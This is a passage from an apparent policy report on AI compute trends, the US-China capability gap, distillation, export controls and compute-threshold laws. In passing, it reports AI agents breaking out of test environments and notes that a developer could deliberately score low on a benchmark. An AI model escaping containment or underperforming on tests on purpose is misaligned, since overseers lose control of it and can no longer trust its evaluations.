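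Forecasts have also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. AI helped software research less than they had predicted, and SWE-bench scores rose surprisingly slowly. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. They thus forecast compute more accurately than capability, which fits the evidence from Epoch AI's trend.

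### Which forecasts the trends support

The trends are good enough to forecast the largest training run and total chip capacity a year or two ahead. A government can use them to make a useful rough estimate of the size of the largest training runs in 2028, though it should allow for an error of about a year's growth. After 2029, the past growth rate is a poor guide even for compute, because developers will probably have much less room to increase their share of the chips.

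General capability is harder to forecast. Extending the ECI trend directly is probably better than calculating capability from compute, because the trend already reflects gains from better methods and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI judged its curves mainly on predictions within six months. Several curves did about equally well on that test, yet they imply different rates of growth after that. It is therefore reasonable to use the trend to forecast next year's capability, but a forecast for 2030 depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chose.

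The trends do not support forecasts of when AI will gain a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. After OpenAI published its loss record, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The same problem applies to compute and to the ECI. A forecaster could know the exact training compute of the largest model in 2028 and still not know whether it had the ability, because that also depends on what its developer trains it to do, which tools it can use and how long it can work on a task. The median AI researcher's forecast for mathematics was wrong by 28 years, even though mathematics had far better benchmarks than most dangerous abilities do.

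## Why is China closer in capability than in compute?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In training compute, China was about 17 months behind at the start of 2025, and American chips outnumber the ones Chinese developers can use by at least 5 to 1.

Most of this mismatch probably arises because capability depends on methods as well as compute, and methods reach China much faster than chips do. Training on the outputs of American models has probably helped too, but nobody has measured how much.

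### Recent estimates of the gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses its own tests, some of them private. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight and closed models only on hacking skills, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. A CNAS report that appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months. Stanford HAI describes model performance as converging at the frontier.

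| Source | Chinese models | Measured on | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| UK AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking skills | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

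Kimi K3 has the shortest lag in the table, and its launch started an argument about whether the United States was still ahead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. scaling01 objected that the favourable results came from a narrow set of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks included none for hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

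How GLM-5.2 compares with American models in CAISI's results depends heavily on the choice of test. The American models are Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91% | 91–96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 75% | 81–90% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Yes | 21% | 38–57% |
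| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 42% | 61–80% |

The PortBench result suggests that Chinese developers train their models to do well on public tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's testing than in DeepSeek's own report. But GLM-5.2 was just as far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. A test's difficulty may matter as much as whether it is public, because better models can't lead by much on a test where every model scores above 90%.

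Artificial Analysis made its index harder in October 2026, adding research tasks and more non-public questions. The top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth on the new version with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the same model had ranked fourth on the old version. Easy tests can therefore explain why some estimates of the gap are as low as one or two months, but they can't explain the whole mismatch with compute. CAISI's estimates include hard private tests and still come to only six to eight months.

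China's true lag is longer than public release dates imply, because American firms have models they haven't released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get Fable 5, a model of similar strength, until June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would therefore be about three and a half months further behind than the public release dates implied. Chinese developers may also hold models back, though scaling01 thinks American firms do more safety testing before release.

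Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The two comparisons overlap heavily, but openness doesn't seem to hold the Chinese models back. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145 on the ECI in September 2025, the same as the open Qwen3 reasoning model from July. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, from August, scored 140.

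### How long a lag should the compute gap produce?

In the argument over Kimi K3, scaling01 asked the more general question of why Chinese developers had been gaining on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025 when American developers had more compute, data and talent. An eightfold lead in compute need not produce a very large lead in capability, because a follower can make up a large ratio quickly if the whole field is moving fast.

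Suppose that developers in both countries have equally good methods at any given time, and that capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The formula for turning a compute ratio into a lag then gains a term for efficiency:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / (ln(yearly compute growth) + ln(yearly efficiency growth))

The table uses compute growth of 4.8 times a year, Epoch AI's rate for models from outside China, with three assumptions about efficiency.

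| Leader's compute advantage | No efficiency growth | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 6.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 13 times | 20 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6.3 a year and compute for the best models grows on trend, a compute advantage of 5 to 8 times gives a lag of 6 to 9 months, close to what Epoch AI and CAISI measure. On these assumptions, little of the mismatch between compute and capability is left to explain. The calculation is crude because it ignores differences in talent and data. The lags would also be longer if compute for the best models grew more slowly than the trend, as it did for two years after GPT-4.

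China's short lag in capability also depends on methods spreading quickly. If Chinese methods were six months out of date and efficiency grew threefold a year, the lag would be about two and a half months longer. Reasoning models are the clearest example. They changed the American trend in the third quarter of 2024, and DeepSeek had a competitive one, R1, by January 2025. That brought China to within about three ECI points of the frontier.

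Ideas and models also move from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and 祁 thinks American companies have absorbed China's ideas for making models cheaper to run. This exchange helps keep methods similar in both countries, but it also means that each country's efficiency comes partly from the other's work.

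### Learning from American models

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

Distillation can transfer a strong model's problem-solving process as well as its final answers. 祁 explains that for a hard programming task, the most valuable training material is often the record of how a strong model explored the code, ran tests and recovered from its mistakes. A developer that collects many such records can train its own model on them with less trial and error, and so with less compute.

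Anthropic has published counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Chinese companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, puts them at a total of at least 44.8 million, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
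| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Anthropic alleges that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. The companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

The number of exchanges doesn't track capability. DeepSeek had by far the fewest, yet CAISI called its V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested by spring 2026. Moonshot, with less than an eighth of Alibaba's total, then released the stronger Kimi K3. This is only weak evidence against distillation, because the figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot date from February and would not include any later copying. They also exclude copying from OpenAI and Google, and a few well-chosen exchanges may be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.

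Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

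The Decoder argues that this pattern supports the allegations of distillation. A student model would presumably learn little about hacking from a teacher whose safeguards block such requests. But GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern: CAISI puts it four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than Z.ai did.

SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real gains and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to make distillation harder, which may provide a better test. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese progress should slow as they restrict access. Kimi's fall in the Artificial Analysis ranking is not yet evidence of a slowdown, because the same model fell when the tests changed.

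### Efficiency and the uses of compute

Another possibility is that Chinese teams get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's data allow a few direct comparisons:

| Model | Country | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
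| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about 1/88 of the compute. This comparison exaggerates the Chinese advantage in efficiency, because Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. A fairer comparison is between Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two open reasoning models released within two weeks of each other. Qwen3 scored about five points higher with almost the same compute, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly.

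At this scale, Chinese teams appear at least as efficient as OpenAI. But training compute doesn't account for what a model learned from a teacher model, so some of the apparent efficiency could come from the teacher. Anthropic and Google publish too little for the same comparison.

Efficient training also doesn't guarantee that a model is efficient to run. scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, beats Opus on only some tests, and uses its reasoning tokens less efficiently. Capability scores don't account for model size or token use, which limit how many copies of a model a country can run.

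National totals overstate the compute gap between developers. OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers and run experiments, and final training runs took a smaller share of its research spending than they did at Z.ai or MiniMax. Parrack estimates the gap between two leading laboratories at only 3.5 to 1.

The compute gap between the best models may be nearly as small. GPT-5 used about 4.4 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, if Epoch AI's two speculative estimates are right. If both developers used the same methods, that ratio would imply a lag of five to seven months. OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's score about five months before Alibaba released Qwen3-Max. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that comparing the largest training runs, such as Grok 3's, exaggerates the mismatch between compute and capability.

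### What the gaps imply for export controls

Supporters of export controls emphasise the compute gap. CNAS (2025) argued that efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1 had not made compute less important. A country with more chips can train larger models, run more copies of them and do more of the experiments that lead to better methods. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls, disrupts distillation and keeps its lead. In the other, it leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

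Critics point to how small the capability gap has stayed. Some, writing in Lawfare, call it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead, though their argument seems to be more about access to models than to chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, objects to the idea of a race only one country can win, and attributes the current controls partly to the belief that governing compute is a way to govern AI.

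In July 2025, CNAS predicted that the capability gap would widen as the controls took effect. In August 2025, GPT-5 led the best Chinese model by about five ECI points. Gemini 3 Pro widened the lead to about nine in November, and by July 2026 it was back to about five, with Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The gap has moved up and down without a clear trend. However, a year is a short time to test the prediction, and Chinese companies have continued to get chips through smuggling and overseas rental.

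The size of the lag can't show whether the controls work, because even a small lag could be much larger than it would be without them. The earlier formula implies that tripling Chinese developers' compute would shorten their lag by four or five months, which is most of the lag that Epoch AI measures. If that is roughly right, the controls could be the main reason China is behind at all. Extra chips would help Chinese developers less if they are short of talent or data instead.

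Large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would provide some evidence on whether a lack of compute is holding Chinese developers back. If they gained a lot of compute and their lag in capability didn't shrink over the following year or so, that explanation would be much weaker.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, uses the compute gap to support a different policy, "pacing the frontier". Several heads of American AI companies had called for this after AI agents broke out of their test environments. Parrack defines pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack assumes that the safety case for pacing is sound and asks whether pacing would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

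Giving up some research speed probably wouldn't forfeit the valuable American lead, which is the ninefold advantage in compute rather than a few months of research. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is what a square-root relationship would give. An American laboratory could therefore slow down somewhat and still keep pace with a Chinese one. It could also spend twice as much compute on research as its Chinese rival and put the rest into safety and security.

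Even if Chinese models became as capable as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. The United States, with nine units, could match that research with half a unit and have 8.5 left for deployment, 17 times as much as China's remaining half. If five American laboratories each used as much compute for research as all of China, the United States would still have 13 times as much left for deployment.

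Parrack adds that pacing may delay laboratories less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might prevent some of these. It would also give laboratories time to improve their security. If security doesn't improve, China could erase the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights.

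Parrack considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute when American companies can't.** This is a serious problem for the argument. All Chinese developers together could use more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI did (2.9 million H100e against 1.74 million). Against a single national project, the leading American laboratory's advantage would become a disadvantage.
- **Export controls might fail while the United States slows down.** The argument can survive a partial failure. If the national ratio fell from 9 to 1 to 5 to 1, matching half of China's compute would take 10% of America's instead of about 6%.
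- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Measurement makes this hard to rule out. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag ran from about one month to six, depending on the index and the method, so a lead of a few months could disappear before analysts agreed that it had.

How quickly China would catch up is a separate question from how far behind it is now. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They distinguish the capability China gets from its own chips, talent and data from the capability it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar means. If the American contribution is large, slower American progress would slow China too. The blogger mtslive, in *America First*, thinks this is plausible for open models from the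 rest of the world.

If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, it would continue during an American pause. Before any such pause, scaling01 projected that the Chinese trend would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That projected lag is a better guide to how long a pause could safely last than the four or five months by which Kimi K3 trailed.

The lead could also become more valuable. 祁 argues that American companies are blocking distillation while using their own best models to develop the next ones, so the lag could grow beyond a few months. METR estimated that Anthropic had progressed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI helped with research. A longer lag would mean that whichever country was ahead gave up more by pacing. 祁 accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in research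 speed.

The available data support Parrack's claim that the United States has far more compute than China, whether the ratio is 5 to 1 or 9 to 1. The data can't yet show whether Chinese developers would keep advancing if American companies slowed down, because American companies have never slowed down for long enough to test this.

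## Which laws use compute thresholds, and how are they built?

Five sets of rules give developers duties once a model passes a certain amount of training compute: the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the others use 10^26. They mostly require developers to assess, document and report risks, and none bans a model for its size.

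### The case for compute as a trigger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available measure for identifying models that need a regulator's attention. Developers can estimate it before training, so a rule can require strong security for the model's weights from the first day of the run. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could deliberately get a low score on a benchmark without weakening the model.

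A compute threshold also exempts developers who can't afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming what they call an optimistic price for renting chips.

The weakest part of the case for compute thresholds is the link between compute and risk. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model, and that any more burdensome safeguards should depend on the evaluation results.

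Other areas of law already use thresholds to trigger further assessment or extra duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and add that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. They also think courts could consider compute even without a threshold, for example as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

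### From an executive order to state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the world's first compute threshold in force. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the US government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. No model on the market exceeded the threshold at the time, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model known to have exceeded the threshold.

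State bills kept the 10^26 threshold. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law, keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost tests with a test of the developer's revenue.

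New York took a similar approach. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original law applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the spending test and the rule on distilled models. Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions in July.

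Other American lawmakers are copying the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also focus on published safety plans. Maldonado notes that a bipartisan draft in the U.S. House, the Great American AI Act, uses California's definition.

### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
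| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP | Can generate language, images or video | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | The developer can rebut the presumption | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Takes effect January 2027 |
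| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Takes effect January 2027, some duties in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | Further criteria based on risk | In force since January 2026, with a year's grace on fines |

The EU's lower figure comes from guidance on applying the Act. Under that guidance, as summarised in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

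A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers developers in more countries than one of 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes some from China, France and Saudi Arabia, but all the models with a published estimate above 10^26 are American. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 therefore doesn't seem to reach any South Korean developer yet. A.X K2, built for the country's sovereign AI programme, used roughly a thirty-sixth of that amount.

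### What counts towards the total

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate the total for every new version. The 1% figure is out of date for reasoning models, since DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero added about 20%.

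The thresholds also count later training. In almost identical wording, the three state laws count the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. It gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

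| Computation used for | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, as a way of improving the model | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| The separate models behind a merged model | Not mentioned in the recital | Not mentioned |

These differences can decide whether a rule applies. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and a fifth as much for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, so the state laws cover the model, but they wouldn't if only pretraining counted. Synthetic data can have the same effect in the EU. If pretraining takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the training data adds 25%, the share Epoch AI estimated for phi-4, the total is just over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

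Merging is harder to classify. Developers can combine the weights of two trained models into one with very little extra computation. If training each original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the merged model builds on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Merging might be a "material modification" under the state laws, but they don't specify whether the developer should add the training compute of the two originals.

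*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer its users.

### Who does the counting

Developers count their own compute. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission when its model crosses 10^25 FLOP. In the American states, a developer decides for itself whether it is a "frontier developer". The definition includes anyone who has started training a model and, in California and New York, intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold, so some duties can begin before training ends.

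The state laws don't require developers to publish the compute figure that triggers them. The transparency report that must accompany a new model covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Officials in both states can ask for more information in the statement, including training compute. Unless they ask for compute, the laws will add little to public records of it.

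The state laws don't include Heim and Koessler's idea of checking figures with cloud companies either. But the California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify when it recommends changes.

### What follows from crossing the line

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

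The American laws have two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

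Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

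This is close to the two-step process that Heim and Koessler proposed. Compute determines which models a developer has to examine, and capability thresholds then help determine the safeguards. But under the state laws, each developer sets its own capability thresholds.

The main differences between the three states are in reporting and enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
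| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires an audit, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes as the first such requirement. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report with sensitive parts removed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the duty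 to publish a frontier AI framework until 2028.

The penalties in the last row apply only to large developers. If a start-up with little revenue but wealthy investors trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have to publish a transparency report but wouldn't face these fines if it didn't. New York also exempts universities in the state when they are doing academic research.

South Korea's safety duties are broadly similar, but the fines are much smaller. According to the law firm Cooley, developers above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The ministry also has a stronger power, which is to suspend a service that threatens safety. Detailed instructions for meeting these duties were still a draft in August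 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to postpone them until it had finished revising the Act.

### Can a developer argue that its model is harmless?

In the EU, a model that exceeds the training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, but its provider can rebut this by showing that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can receive systemic-risk status either through this capability test, with its compute presumption, or through a decision by the Commission, which can designate a model below the threshold.

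The American state laws have no equivalent of either route. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. This makes them more predictable, but it also means they can't correct for large differences in efficiency, such as the one between DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3.

South Korea's draft rules would impose safety duties only on models that exceed 10^26 FLOP and also meet other conditions. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combines the compute threshold with risk-based criteria, and Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* also describes further conditions in the draft decree. Unlike in the EU, a smaller model would not fall under these duties just because it is high-risk.

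### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when such a company takes on a provider's duties. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that small modifications shouldn't trigger all of the AI Act's obligations.

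Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. Even reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, the same proportion as for R1-Zero, would be below the limit.

The overview also gives fixed limits for companies that can't find out how much compute the original model took. These are one third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The higher limit, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

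A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. The rule seems to leave a gap for repeated modifications, because three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and nearly double the total without any of them becoming a provider.

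California's and New York's laws instead define a frontier developer as someone who uses, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. The most natural reading is that the original developer's compute doesn't count toward the total of a company that fine-tunes the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's definition excludes companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models.

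This could make the state test stricter than the EU's for very large models. If someone modified a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, 10^26 FLOP would be about 11% of the original model's compute, while the EU's threshold is one third.

### Who can change the number

The Commission has the most freedom to revise its thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The 10^23 figure is even easier to change because it is in guidelines, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) expects to evolve with the technology. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

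South Korea's number comes from a decree under the Act, so the government can revise it without a new act of parliament.

The American states wrote the 10^26 threshold into their statutes. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law doesn't include this power.

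New York's new AI office and Illinois's emergency management agency will also recommend changes, starting in 2028 and 2029. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lets the office make rules to implement the law and consider new reporting requirements, but doesn't expressly let it change the compute threshold.

A future federal law could let an agency change the law's compute threshold, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that legal obstacles could slow updates. One is that the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress should therefore state explicitly that the agency may change the threshold.

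### Rules with other triggers

China has no compute threshold for AI models in force. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute went into the model. Pistillo and colleagues cite a draft AI law, proposed by Chinese scholars in 2024, that would have placed special duties on foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use. The draft gave no number for compute.

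Many rules depend on what people use AI for. South Korea's Act has a separate category of "high-impact" AI for areas such as healthcare, energy and hiring. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall into both the high-impact and high-compute categories and have to meet the duties of each. The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses. Heim and Koessler support this division, because biased hiring software can do the same harm whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

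The US government also has a voluntary scheme under a federal executive order. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the scheme covers. This avoids the problem of a fixed number, but a developer can't tell from its training plans whether its next model will be included.

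## How quickly do fixed thresholds go out of date, and what could replace them?

If the largest training run grows 5 times a year, it moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 1.4 years:

ln(10) / ln(5) ≈ 1.43 years

The record for training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate it rises tenfold in 1.8 years. The actual gap between the first known model above 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, March 2023) and the first above 10^26 (Grok 3, February 2025) was slightly longer. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 9.4 times the threshold in the American state laws.

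Whether a threshold should go up or down to stay current depends on its purpose. The EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. To cover only models as close to the frontier as a 10^25 FLOP model was then, the threshold would need to rise with the record for training compute, to about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. To cover every model as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was then, it would need to fall, since better methods get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would now be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the first figure and little more than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

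### How many models will pass each threshold

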